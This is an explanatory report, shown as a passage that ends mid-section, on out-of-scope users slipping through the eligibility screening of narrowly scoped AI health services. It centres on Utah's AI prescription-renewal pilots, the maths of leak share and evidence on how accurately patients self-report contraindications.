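# Out-of-scope users in narrowly scoped AI deployments

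## What a validated population is, and how a user outside it gets in

An out-of-scope user is a person who uses an automated service without meeting the conditions under which it may act, whether or not the person knows that. Out-of-scope users are now a practical concern because regulators and companies clear some AI systems for only a narrow group of people and use a questionnaire for much of the screening. Utah's AI prescription-renewal pilot, which began in 2026, covers only patients with chronic conditions who are already on stable treatment (Medical Economics, 2026). People outside such a group also apply, mostly in good faith, and some pass the screening.

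A system's *validated population* is the people on whom developers or researchers tested it and for whom its measured performance holds. Its *deployment scope* is the users, tasks and conditions for which it has authority to act. An out-of-scope user is outside the deployment scope and often outside the validated population too, in which case nobody has measured how well the system works for that person.

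### Why a test result holds only for people like those tested

Suppose a system handles 99% of renewals correctly in a trial. That figure is an average over the people in the trial, so it can change for a different group even if the software stays the same.

Medical statisticians have studied this problem in clinical prediction models, which estimate a patient's risk of some event. Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted validation*, argue that nobody should call such a model "valid" without saying for whom. Their example is T-MACS, a model that estimates whether an emergency patient with chest pain is having a heart attack. Its developers built it on data from one Manchester hospital and checked it at others in the same city. A London hospital that wants to use it needs to test it again because its patients are different. Sperrin and colleagues call the difference between the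 people tested and the people on whom a model will be used a "validation gap". Some gap always exists, if only because use comes later than testing.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, collected examples of these differences and traced them to variation in patients and measurements and to changes over time. In a study of women with ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of the patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% at the other centres. A model trained at the specialist centres would start from too high a baseline risk at the others.

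A model's test score can also mislead when it reflects how the data was collected. One image-reading model for hip fractures scored 0.78 on the c-statistic, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When researchers compared only patients matched on traits such as age and sex and on hospital details such as scanner model, the score fell to 0.52. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from the circumstances of the scan, and there is little reason to expect that skill to carry over to another hospital.

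A model can also become less accurate as time passes. EuroSCORE predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. In a study of British and Irish operations from 2001 to 2011, its predicted death rate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

Broad testing helps but doesn't remove the problem. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* describes a mortality model for cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) that its developers built with data from 7,239 patients at 115 centres. Its score on a similar scale was 0.768 in the poorer countries and 0.867 in upper-middle-income ones. It then did well on 28,670 US veterans, but 96% of them were men, so the result doesn't establish how well its risk estimates fit women.

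This also applies beyond risk formulas. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that every trial of an AI system specify the population, task, organisation and system version for which its findings hold, and treats a single trial as evidence about one configuration.

### From a limit of testing to a condition of use

Medicine labels have long turned limits of this kind into rules. Nobody has studied lisinopril, a common blood-pressure tablet, in children at doses above 0.61 mg per kilogram of body weight, and the current US label, RemedyRepack's *Lisinopril tablets, for oral use* (2026), sets that dose as their maximum. The label also advises against giving the drug to children under six.

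A deployment scope does the same for an AI system. If the developers tested the system on adults who had taken the same dose for a year, "adult" and "same dose for a year" become eligibility requirements. Other requirements may come from known dangers. A scope might exclude anyone with a *contraindication*, a condition or medicine that makes a treatment unsafe for them. It might also restrict *polypharmacy*, taking many medicines at once, which researchers often define as five or more.

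The *eligibility gate* is the set of checks that determine whether the system may act for a user. Some checks use records, while others rely on *self-report*, which is information that only the user supplies and nothing else confirms. A *false admission* occurs when the gate lets an out-of-scope user through, and a *false refusal* occurs when it turns away or refers an eligible user. When the system withholds its answer or action, that is *abstention*, and if it hands the case to a human professional, that is *escalation*.

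The conditions only approximate the validated population. Van Calster and colleagues point out that patients differ between centres even when every centre applies the same entry criteria, so a user can meet every condition and still be unlike the people in the trial. In that case the conditions are too loose, whereas an out-of-scope user can get in even when the conditions are sound, because the gate fails to enforce them.

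### A renewal that should have gone to a doctor

Joan, an invented patient, is 67 and has taken 20 mg of lisinopril a day for six years. Since her doctor last saw her eleven months ago, she has developed chronic kidney disease, lasting damage that leaves the kidneys less able to clean the blood. She uses a prescription renewal service that accepts only stable patients with no new conditions. She reports that she feels well and does not mention her kidneys, and the service renews her prescription.

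The renewal may be harmless. Kidney disease is not among the contraindications on the drug's label, and NHS's *Lisinopril* lists kidney problems caused by diabetes among the drug's uses. But the 2014 brand-name label, FDA's *Zestril (lisinopril) tablets, for oral use*, warns that people with chronic kidney disease may be at particular risk of sudden kidney failure on the drug. It calls for periodic checks of kidney function and of potassium in the blood, which the drug can raise. For people whose kidneys work very poorly, it halves the usual starting dose or lowers it further. A doctor who knew about Joan's kidneys would probably order a blood test and might then renew the same tablets. The service skipped that judgement, and its trial on stable patients doesn't show how often skipping it does harm.

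Cases like Joan's are common. CDC's *Chronic Kidney Disease in the United States* (2026) estimates that 21% of adults with high blood pressure have kidney disease. The estimate is based on a single round of tests per person, and the agency warns that it may be too high. A history of safe prescribing also doesn't guarantee that a prescription is still safe. The chair of Utah's medical board told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that patients seen again after six months have often had a change in their medical history.

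### Five routes through the gate

Joan may not know. CDC estimates that 87% of adults with chronic kidney disease are unaware of it. Early disease often goes unnoticed, and if nobody has tested her, asking about diagnoses won't reveal it. If somebody has tested her, she may never have learned the result. *Factors associated with awareness of chronic kidney disease* illustrates both situations. Among 13,489 people with the disease, only 1,614 had a related disease code, and fewer than a fifth of those 1,614 knew they had it.

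She may know something relevant but misunderstand the question. If a clinic told her that her "kidney function is a bit low" and the form asks about "chronic kidney disease", she could answer no in good faith. In the interviews behind *Provider perspectives on chronic kidney disease diagnosis delivery*, none of the primary-care doctors used the term "chronic kidney disease" with patients, though just over half of the kidney specialists did. *CKD Awareness in the General Population* compared several wordings of the question among 2,046 adults, 424 of whom had kidney disease by laboratory test. Asking about "kidney damage" identified 2.2% of those with the disease, and asking about a "kidney problem" identified 5.2%. A question that combined weak kidneys, failing kidneys and kidney disease identified 19.5%, which still missed about four in five.

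She may also have forgotten the result, which a nurse mentioned eight months ago, among other things, before a knee operation. There is little direct evidence on forgetting, because a wrong "no" looks the same whatever caused it. According to *Sex differences in chronic kidney disease awareness among US adults*, the answer to a survey question about kidneys depends on recall and comprehension, and on whether anyone tested the person and told them the result.

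Gaffney, Blakeman and colleagues (2014) ran into the same difficulty in *Predictors of patient self-report of chronic kidney disease*. They gave a list of 17 conditions to 436 English patients whose general practices had registered them as having moderate kidney disease, and 227 (52%) did not tick "kidney problems". They do not conclude that all 227 were unaware. Some may have known of the result but not thought of it as a problem, particularly if a doctor had presented it as ordinary ageing.

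Fourth, Joan may conceal it because she suspects that a "yes" means an appointment and a gap in her tablets. Levy, Scherer and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information*, surveyed two online samples of US adults. In the younger sample, 81% had at some time in their lives avoided telling a clinician something relevant, compared with 61% in the sample aged 50 and over. Those figures include matters as mild as not exercising. Fewer people had deliberately not mentioned a medicine (15.5% and 10.4%). The most common reason for withholding information was not wanting to be judged or lectured.

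In the last route, Joan gets through the gate even though she answers every question truthfully. The form covers allergies, side effects, pregnancy and new medicines, but has no question about kidneys. Human clinicians also fail to ask relevant questions. Levy and colleagues cite a review of cancer patients who had not disclosed their use of alternative medicine, in which "clinicians not asking" was among the most common explanations.

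The routes are worth separating because their remedies differ. Plainer wording can help a patient who misunderstood, and a reminder or a list of examples can help one who forgot. Neither helps a patient whom nobody has tested. Adding a question closes the gap in the form, but people can also misread that question or answer it falsely.

### An ordinary form from the wrong person

*Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* is a family of engineering methods that flag inputs unlike the data from which developers built a model. The name comes from machine learning, where performance in a new population is called "out-of-distribution generalization". *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling* explains that this is the counterpart of what medical researchers test by external validation.

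Such flags are useful. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) grouped patients at external hospitals by how closely they resembled the development data. At three hospitals, a substantial share of patients fell into the dissimilar group, where error rates were considerably higher, and the paper recommends adapting the model to them. At two others, this group was small enough that a filter for unusual cases might suffice.

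Joan's form would pass that filter. A woman of 67 on 20 mg of lisinopril who reports no new conditions is about as typical an applicant as the service will get. Suppose her neighbour, who is the same age and has healthy kidneys, takes the same dose and submits an identical form. Any rule based only on the form must treat them alike. Telling them apart requires information the form doesn't contain, such as a blood result, a pharmacy record or the answer to a question the service has not yet asked.

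Conversely, a 96-year-old who takes a rarely used dose and types in a mixture of two languages may look very unusual but be fully eligible, because eligibility depends on the person and not on how unusual their input is.

### The leak share

The *leak share* is the fraction of admitted users who are out of scope. Three quantities determine it:

- *p*, the share of applicants who are ineligible;
- *s*, the fraction of ineligible applicants whom the gate stops;
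- *c*, the fraction of eligible applicants whom the gate admits.

The ineligible people who get in make up p(1 − s) of all applicants, and the eligible people who get in make up (1 − p)c. So:

**leak share = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c]**

With 1,000 applicants, p = 10%, s = 80% and c = 90%, the gate stops 80 of the 100 ineligible applicants and admits 20. It admits 810 of the 900 eligible applicants and refuses 90. The service therefore acts for 830 people, 20 of them ineligible, so the leak share is 20/830, or about 2.4%. The gate also turns away more eligible people (90) than ineligible ones (80), although it refuses only 10% of eligible applicants and 80% of ineligible ones.

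Out-of-scope users can account for a large share of wrong decisions even when they make up only 2.4% of users. Suppose the system makes a wrong decision for 1% of eligible users and, because nobody built or tested it for them, for 20% of the others. With these invented error rates, out-of-scope users account for about a third of all wrong decisions.

In the next case, p rises while the gate stays the same. CDC breaks its estimate down by age, and those figures are realistic values of p if kidney disease is the only ground for exclusion and applicants resemble other adults with high blood pressure.

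| Applicants | p | Leak share (s = 80%, c = 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure, aged 18–44 | 8% | 1.9% |
| Worked example | 10% | 2.4% |
| High blood pressure, aged 45–64 | 16% | 4.1% |
| High blood pressure, all adults | 21% | 5.6% |
| High blood pressure, aged 65 and over | 39% | 12.4% |

Between the worked example and Joan's age group, p grows about fourfold and the leak share about fivefold, because there are more ineligible people and fewer eligible ones to dilute them. If a developer measures the leak share among forty-year-olds and then opens the service to pensioners, the leak share will change even if the questions stay the same. Doctors know this effect from diagnostic tests. *Hidden Signals in Serum Protein Electrophoresis* notes that a change in how common a disease is can by itself change a test's predictive value.

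Stricter screening does not always help, either. If a new question deters eligible users without excluding any ineligible ones, so that c falls from 90% to 60%, the leak share in the worked example rises from 2.4% to 3.6%.

In most such calculations, s is the least reliable number. It is an average over all the routes, and it is zero for people who are ineligible for a reason that no check covers. If they make up a quarter of ineligible applicants, s cannot exceed 75%, however well the other checks work. It also varies with severity. In Gaffney and colleagues' sample, 58% of patients in the milder half of moderate kidney disease left the box unticked, against 34% in the more serious half. Questions about an illness will therefore tend to catch more of the sicker patients, which is somewhat reassuring.

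For Joan's condition, 80% looks very generous. If the only check were a single question about kidney disease, and everyone who knew they had it answered truthfully, CDC's figure that 87% of people with the disease are unaware of it would put s at 13%. With p = 21% and c = 90%, the leak share is then 20.4%, so admitted users would be almost as likely to have kidney disease as applicants. This estimate is crude because awareness may be better among people in treatment for high blood pressure than among adults at large, and a sensible rule might admit many people with early disease.

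## The eligibility gate of a prescription-renewal agent

Joan and her renewal service are invented, but Utah has a real service of this kind and has published the rules for it. Doctronic, a US company, runs a free health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. In Utah, its AI also processes prescription renewals under an agreement that describes each step between the request and the pharmacy.

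### The legal basis

Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to renew prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can sign an agreement that relaxes such a rule for one company and one use, initially for up to 12 months, if the agency that regulates the field also signs. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the main reason for these agreements is to gather evidence on whether the rule should change.

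Doctronic's terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "draft", the parties signed it on 23 and 24 October 2025, and the state announced the pilot the following January. The licensing division promises to take no action against Doctronic over AI-authorised renewals for Utah residents, provided the company follows the protocol it wrote and attached to the agreement.

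If the AI follows that protocol, the agreement treats it as meeting the telehealth law's requirement to document a patient's history and symptoms, and as not violating a subsection on patient-generated medical histories. So an interview in which patients mostly describe themselves legally replaces a clinician's history-taking.

The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal rules still don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene.

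### From the account to the pharmacy

An applicant opens a free account and acknowledges several disclosures, including that they are dealing with an AI. An outside firm, probably CLEAR or ID.me, then verifies their identity to the US federal standard IAL2. This check also stops one person from collecting several refills through several accounts.

Next the applicant photographs an old prescription label or the pill bottle. Image-recognition software reads the drug, the dose and the name, and compares the name with the applicant's verified identity. If the software can't match the name, the system abstains without escalating the case to a clinician. It displays a message that it cannot help and gives an email address for technical support.

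Doctronic then queries Surescripts, a network that carries prescriptions between US prescribers and pharmacies and keeps a history of them. If the query finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a Utah-licensed provider.

If nothing conflicts, the AI conducts an eight-part interview. It covers:

1. the exact drug, dose, frequency and route;
2. the condition that the drug treats;
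3. whether the drug is working;
4. side effects;
5. other medicines and supplements;
6. recent changes in chronic conditions, new medical events and whether the patient has had the appropriate laboratory tests;
7. allergies;
8. symptoms related to the drug or the condition.

The AI compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply or escalates to a physician. It must escalate if a case falls outside the guidelines, information conflicts, the patient's condition suggests a complication from the drug, or complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds". The agreement gives no values for these thresholds. A patient can ask for a human at any point, and a pharmacist can send a renewal back. In the pilot's first phase, a physician also approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy.

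The state's FAQ describes the refill pilots as covering only "stable, existing prescriptions". The agreement doesn't define "stable", and it sets no minimum time on the drug, no minimum age, no limit on the number of medicines and no list of disqualifying illnesses. In practice, a patient is eligible if the AI finds nothing wrong in the interview. This makes false admissions hard to count, because an auditor first has to decide who should have been ineligible.

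### Who vouches for each condition

The table breaks the protocol into separate conditions and shows where the evidence for each comes from.

| Condition | What the gate uses | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant is the person named on the prescription | Identity check and label | Document |
| The applicant lives in Utah | No separate check | Identity document, perhaps |
| A licensed provider prescribed the drug | Label or bottle, Surescripts | Document and database |
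| The dose and schedule are current | Surescripts | Database |
| The drug is on the approved list | Label | Document |
| The patient takes it for an accepted reason | Interview | Patient alone |
| The drug still works | Interview | Patient alone |
| There are no new side effects | Interview | Patient alone |
| Other prescription medicines don't interact with it | Interview, possibly Surescripts | Patient, perhaps database |
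| Supplements don't interact with it | Interview | Patient alone |
| There is no new diagnosis or medical event | Interview | Patient alone |
| Laboratory tests are up to date | Interview | Patient alone |
| There are no new allergies | Interview | Patient alone |
| There are no worrying symptoms | Interview | Patient alone |
| The patient has not used up the refills allowed between clinician visits | Not specified | Doctronic's own records, or patient |

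The agent relies solely on the user's own report for eight of the 15 conditions. Documents and databases can show that a prescription is genuine and current, but they provide very little evidence about whether it still suits the patient.

The entry for prescription medicines is uncertain because the protocol mentions Surescripts only as a way to find the latest prescription and doesn't state that the interaction check uses the same data. Surescripts data would not include a supplement bought off the shelf.

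The state recognises the limits of this data. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), written in May, calls a Surescripts history "a fill record" and contrasts it with the clinical narrative in a full health record. The memo lists facts that a health record may contain but a patient may not volunteer, starting with newly developed chronic kidney disease. Others include a recent pregnancy and a hospital discharge summary showing that a doctor stopped a drug while the old prescription still looked active.

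Lisinopril is on Doctronic's list, so Joan could apply. Her identity would check out, and her bottle and Surescripts would both show 20 mg. The outcome would then depend on the sixth part of the interview. That is better than a form with no relevant question, but it works only if she knows about her kidney diagnosis and recognises it as a change worth reporting. The laboratory item is also weak because the protocol asks whether the patient has *completed* the appropriate tests but doesn't call for the results. Joan could truthfully answer that she had a blood test in the spring without ever having heard that it was abnormal.

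Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first phase, reviewing physicians judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered. A physician who reads the interview can spot a bad inference from the patient's answers, but is unlikely to notice a diagnosis missing from them.

### Legion Health's narrower gate

Legion Health, a psychiatry clinic that combines AI with licensed clinicians, has a separate agreement. In a comparison of the two companies, the Utah Department of Commerce describes Legion's scope as "narrowly tailored". The company's AI may renew only maintenance psychiatric medicines such as SSRIs, a common group of drugs for depression and anxiety. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose, or prescribe controlled substances, benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) or antipsychotics.

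According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, patients verify their identity and prescription and answer "a few targeted questions". The case goes to a clinician if there is any sign of suicidal thinking, severe side effects, mania or pregnancy, or if the patient requests it.

Doctronic's list also includes SSRIs such as sertraline and fluoxetine, so a patient on sertraline could apply to either company. Doctronic's protocol doesn't mention suicidal thinking, mania or pregnancy. Its AI may well ask about them, but the agreement leaves that to the general thresholds. Legion's rule is easier to audit because a reviewer can count the pregnant patients among the admitted users.

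The evidence behind Legion's triggers is no stronger, though. A woman in early pregnancy may not know she is pregnant, and a patient in a manic episode may feel unusually well. The May memo mentions that a bipolar diagnosis since the last visit matters for a patient on an SSRI, and that the patient may not bring it up.

The software can enforce Legion's limits on drugs without asking the patient anything. If benzodiazepines are not on the list, patients can't renew them through it, whatever they answer. But a ban on renewing antipsychotics doesn't by itself exclude people who take them, who could still request a refill of an antidepressant.

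### The pilots approved in October 2026

Two of Utah's three newer pilots, Nolla Health's and Expect Fitness's, go beyond renewals. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that all three could eventually provide medicines and care plans without human review.

Nolla Health's system writes first prescriptions for acne, starting at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). It prescribes creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. The state's FAQ lists the exclusions: people under 18, severe acne (a score above 3.5 on a standard grading scale), pregnancy, breastfeeding, known contraindications and organ impairment.

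The system chooses among preapproved treatments using facial images and structured clinical data, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The images provide direct evidence of the condition, which Doctronic's gate lacks. A photograph can show how severe the acne is without relying on the patient's opinion, but it can't show a pregnancy or a damaged liver, so those exclusions still depend largely on the patient's answers.

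The FAQ calls for "deterministic, rules-based guardrails" in pilots that start new treatments. A deterministic rule always gives the same output for the same input, which protects against an erratic model but not against a wrong input. For example, a rule that blocks every patient marked as pregnant will admit a pregnant patient who ticked "no". The restriction to low-risk skin treatments probably does more to limit the harm from such errors.

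August AI, a health companion app, has approval for routine refills. Its eligibility rules are much like Doctronic's. The app requires an existing prescription from a licensed clinician, checks the patient's identity and prescription, and escalates when information conflicts or the patient's status suggests a problem.

Expect Fitness offers online physical therapy for the pelvic floor, the muscles that support the bladder and bowel. The service is scoped to adult women and includes assessments, symptom screening, conservative exercises and related care tools. The screening depends heavily on what the user reports.

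Nolla and Expect Fitness have a harder screening task than the refill services in one respect. A renewal patient has at least seen a clinician who judged the drug suitable at the time, while a new acne or pelvic-floor patient may have neither an earlier clinical judgement nor a prescription bottle to photograph. But the treatments Nolla and Expect Fitness offer are milder than many drugs on Doctronic's list.

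### Five hundred patients with a different problem

The main performance evidence in Doctronic's proposal is *Toward the Autonomous AI Doctor*, a study that compared the company's AI with board-certified clinicians on 500 urgent-care telehealth encounters. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans aligned in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers rated the AI's performance superior in 36.1% of cases. Two of the study's eight authors, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, are the company's founders.

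The study also found no "clinical hallucinations", meaning invented medical content, in 500 encounters. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%.

These are good results for urgent care, but prescription renewal involves different patients and a different task. People go to urgent care because something is wrong, and they come ready to describe it, while renewal patients want more of the same medication and may see nothing to report. The urgent-care clinician has to work out what the problem is, whereas a renewal decision depends on whether anything has changed since another clinician diagnosed it.

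The AI's diagnosis differed from the clinician's in 19% of the study's encounters, but their plans differed in only 0.8%, so in at least 18% of encounters they disagreed about the illness and still proposed compatible treatment. That may be harmless when several minor illnesses call for the same advice. It is less reassuring for renewals, where one unknown diagnosis can mean that the patient needs a blood test before the prescription is renewed.

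The state makes a similar distinction in its May memo, though in a discussion of health records. It says that information from between visits matters most in chronic care, and concedes that neither one Surescripts query nor one AI conversation reliably captures it. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* summarises a JAMA Health Forum analysis that credited Doctronic's pilot with meaningful guardrails but criticised the limited evidence from before deployment.

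So when the pilot opened, the people Doctronic was authorised to serve were largely outside the population validated in its main study. The first-phase reviews can start to fill that gap with data on real renewals, which is a fair argument for having them.

### The drug list and the laboratory

The original list has 192 entries, from acetaminophen to vitamin E. In its May memo, the state office describes them as maintenance medicines and says the list explicitly excludes controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and "drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring". The signed protocol explicitly excludes only controlled substances, and the claim about laboratory monitoring is hard to reconcile with the list.

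Joan's drug is an example, since its brand-name label calls for periodic checks of kidney function and potassium. The memo itself supplies several more:

- It describes creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list.
- It describes liver enzymes as relevant to statins, and the list has five of them.
- For chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list, it proposes a basic metabolic panel (a set of blood tests) within 30 days of the first refill.
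- For apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots, and clopidogrel, which stops platelets from clumping, it proposes that the system release no refill without current laboratory values on file.

The office may have meant only drugs such as warfarin and lithium, for which doctors set the dose by frequent blood tests, and neither is on the list. But the office later argues in the memo that the list already excludes the drugs for which a full health record would matter most, and it uses that argument to justify not requiring such records. That argument depends on the broader claim being true.

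"Maintenance medicines" is also a loose description of the drugs. The list includes benzonatate for coughs, a three-drug cough and cold mixture, and loperamide for diarrhoea. Some patients may need these for long periods. But a request to renew a cough medicine more likely means that a new illness has begun or an old one has not cleared up, so "nothing has changed" is a poor assumption.

The memo's proposals for riskier drugs would strengthen the gate. For the clot-preventing drugs and clopidogrel, the AI would ask about bleeding, neurological symptoms, new painkillers and planned procedures, and refer any "yes" to a physician. Those answers would still be self-reported, so the rule about laboratory values would be a stronger check because it would rely on a document instead of the patient's word. The office also proposed physician visits at fixed intervals, starting at about day 90 for the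 clot-preventing drugs, clopidogrel and chlorthalidone, and at day 60 for long-term prednisone, a steroid.

It is unclear how much of this Doctronic has adopted. The FAQ's list of contract changes includes the removal of flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a barbiturate in a headache mixture, along with a new rule for moving between phases. It has no entry on laboratory values. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that the company had left out all injectables for safety but would like to add some diabetes medicines and GLP-1 drugs once the system has proved safe. Each addition would bring in patients with different risks, and the old leak share would no longer apply.

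### The Medical Licensing Board objects

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state office and recommended that it suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of the Board's 14 members signed the letter. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live.

They argued on clinical grounds that a refill is a medical decision. Each one, they wrote, requires a fresh assessment of the dose, side effects, contraindications and new drug interactions, and patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In its proposal, Doctronic instead describes routine refills as lower-risk encounters that can justify lighter regulation.

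The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the directors of the licensing division and the AI office pointed out that a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal and concluded that the pilot was already operating at the standard of care. They listed the interview, the limits on scope and the escalation rules as further safeguards. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that the Board's role was advisory, and that such recommendations should come from public meetings.

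Physician review before dispatch was a strong answer to the demand for *immediate* suspension, since no AI decision was reaching a pharmacy unchecked. It addresses the clinical argument less well, because it is temporary by design and the physician still depends on what the patient told the AI. The directors described the interview as mirroring human clinical decision-making, but a doctor with the patient's chart can also look up recent lab results, such as last month's creatinine.

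The Board's picture of ordinary practice is also open to question. According to the state's May memo, busy clinics often process refills in a queue, where a covering clinician may give each request little individual review, though national data on this are limited. Utah also lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. If many human renewals involve no real reassessment, it is fairer to compare Doctronic with those renewals than with a careful appointment. Neither side has published data on how often each route misses a patient like Joan.

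Relations between the office and the Board have since improved. They have formed a joint working group to consider new proposals. In State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the Board, the office asked members to help evaluate about 40 more proposals.

### Who pays for a false admission

The agreement suspends enforcement by the licensing division but leaves patients' legal remedies intact. But according to the May memo, Doctronic asserted in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied that its services created a doctor–patient relationship, and disclaimed liability for harm from delayed care or from misreading the platform's output. It also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

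The state office objected that Doctronic was helping to issue real prescriptions and was in effect exercising clinical judgement. It proposed that the company delete the malpractice clause, drop the denial of a doctor–patient relationship for renewals, and stop applying the cap to claims over renewal decisions. It was concerned that a court might read such terms as limiting the company's duty of care.

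This matters for out-of-scope users. Suppose the service renews Joan's tablets and her kidneys fail. Doctronic could argue that she gave a wrong answer, and she could reply that the company chose to rely on her answer. Under the old terms, she might have faced the malpractice disclaimer and the cap before anyone considered that argument.

The state's slides list updated terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot. The FAQ now states that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or self-insure. Every prescription also carries a licensed physician's name. It is still unclear how a court would divide responsibility among that physician, the company and a patient who gave wrong answers.

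### Status at the end of 2026

| Pilot | Task | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renewals from a list of about 190 drugs | First term ended in October 2026; continuation requires a decision by the state |
| Legion Health | Renewals of psychiatric medicines | In its 12-month term, which began in March 2026 |
| Nolla Health | First prescriptions and refills for acne | Active; term ends on 5 October 2027 |
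| August AI | Routine renewals | Approved; not yet started on 8 October 2026 |
| Expect Fitness | Pelvic-floor therapy | Approved; not yet started on 8 October 2026 |

Nolla's system was already prescribing for some patients in October, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Doctronic's position is the least certain. Its agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the FAQ mentions up to two extensions. The agreement requires the office to rule on an extension request before the first term ends. The FAQ gives October 2026 as the end of the pilot's term and records no decision to continue it.

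## How accurately people report their own eligibility

Utah's refill services rely on patients' own answers for most of the clinical facts behind a renewal. Much of the evidence on the accuracy of such answers comes from studies of contraception, because researchers wanted to know whether women could safely get the pill without seeing a doctor. In a typical study, each woman answers screening questions and is then assessed by a professional. Researchers compare the two results to count how many women would have been wrongly accepted or refused based on their answers alone.

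### A checklist against an open question

The combined pill contains oestrogen and is unsafe for women with certain conditions, such as high blood pressure and some kinds of migraine. *Accuracy of self-screening for contraindications to combined oral contraceptive use* (Grossman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2008) reports a study of 1,271 women aged 18 to 49, recruited at two shopping malls and a flea market in El Paso, Texas. The researchers first asked each woman whether she thought the pill was medically safe for her. She then completed a checklist of contraindications from the World Health Organization's criteria. Finally, a nurse practitioner who didn't know her answers interviewed her and measured her blood pressure.

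The checklist missed 16.8% of the women with a contraindication, and the women it missed made up 6.6% of the sample. So about 39% of the sample must have had a contraindication. That figure makes it possible to calculate how each method would perform as a gate.

| | Open question | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Contraindicated women stopped (*s*) | 56.2% | 83.2% |
| Eligible women admitted (*c*) | 57.6% | 88.8% |
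| False admissions, as a share of all women | 17% | 6.6% |
| False refusals, as a share of all women | 26% | 7% |
| Leak share | 33% | 11% |

The open question of whether women thought the pill was safe for them was almost useless for screening. If a pharmacy had sold the pill to every woman who thought it was safe for her, a third of the buyers would have had a contraindication, compared with 39% if it had asked nothing. It would also have turned away more than 40% of the women who could safely take the pill.

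The checklist probably does better because the person has less to work out. To answer "is this drug safe for you?", a woman has to know which conditions matter, remember whether she has any of them, and judge how serious they are. With a checklist, she only has to recognise her own conditions, because whoever wrote it has already decided which ones matter. A checklist also keeps out irrelevant worries. The Guttmacher Institute describes a comparison of women's self-assessments with nurses' assessments in which 14% of the women gave medically invalid reasons for being ineligible, such as fear of side effects or a partner's disapproval of family planning, compared with 3% of the nurses.

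Doctronic's interview covers "new medical events," but the published protocol doesn't specify the wording. The AI might ask only whether anything has changed, which is nearly an open question, or it might go through the conditions that matter for the particular drug, which is more like the checklist.

*Self-screening for contraindications to oral contraceptive use* (2007), an earlier conference report of the El Paso study, includes an estimate that about 6% of US women on the combined pill have a contraindication, even with clinicians doing the screening. This suggests that ordinary care also lets some ineligible people through. The figure isn't strictly comparable with the 11% leak share, because the shoppers were not applying for the pill and may have been less healthy than women who take it.

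### The conditions people miss

Most of the women the checklist wrongly admitted in El Paso had high blood pressure they didn't know about. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so a woman who has never had a reading, or had a normal one years ago, will truthfully answer no. The conference report gives a lower miss rate, 1.8%, at the cut-off for severe high blood pressure, so most of the women the checklist missed seem to have had the milder form.

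Women who wrongly ruled themselves out did so mainly because of the migraine criterion. The pill's criteria depend on the type of headache, which is hard to classify without training, so many women with ordinary headaches judged themselves ineligible.

A better description of migraine might well reduce the refusals, but it wouldn't identify women with unmeasured high blood pressure. Grossman and colleagues concluded that selling the pill over the counter would probably be safe, especially for younger women and if sellers encouraged a separate blood pressure check. Younger and better-educated women screened themselves more accurately, so self-screening may be less accurate in services whose users are mostly older.

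Asking people for a number instead of a diagnosis helps only if they can give an accurate one. *Agreement between self-reported and researcher-measured height, weight and blood pressure measurements* examined this for online pill prescribing. Body mass index calculated from women's self-reported height and weight agreed substantially with the researchers' measurements, but self-reported blood pressure agreed poorly. Some of the disagreement may be harmless, since blood pressure varies through the day and tends to rise in front of a clinician. But it may also come from faulty home measurement or faulty reporting, and a prescriber who sees only the number can't tell the cause.

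### Two records of the same woman's answers

Other studies have reported much better results. At six public family-planning clinics in the Seattle area, 399 women filled in a 20-item questionnaire about their medical history, and their providers completed a matching form. Their answers agreed 96% of the time overall and well over 90% of the time on high blood pressure.

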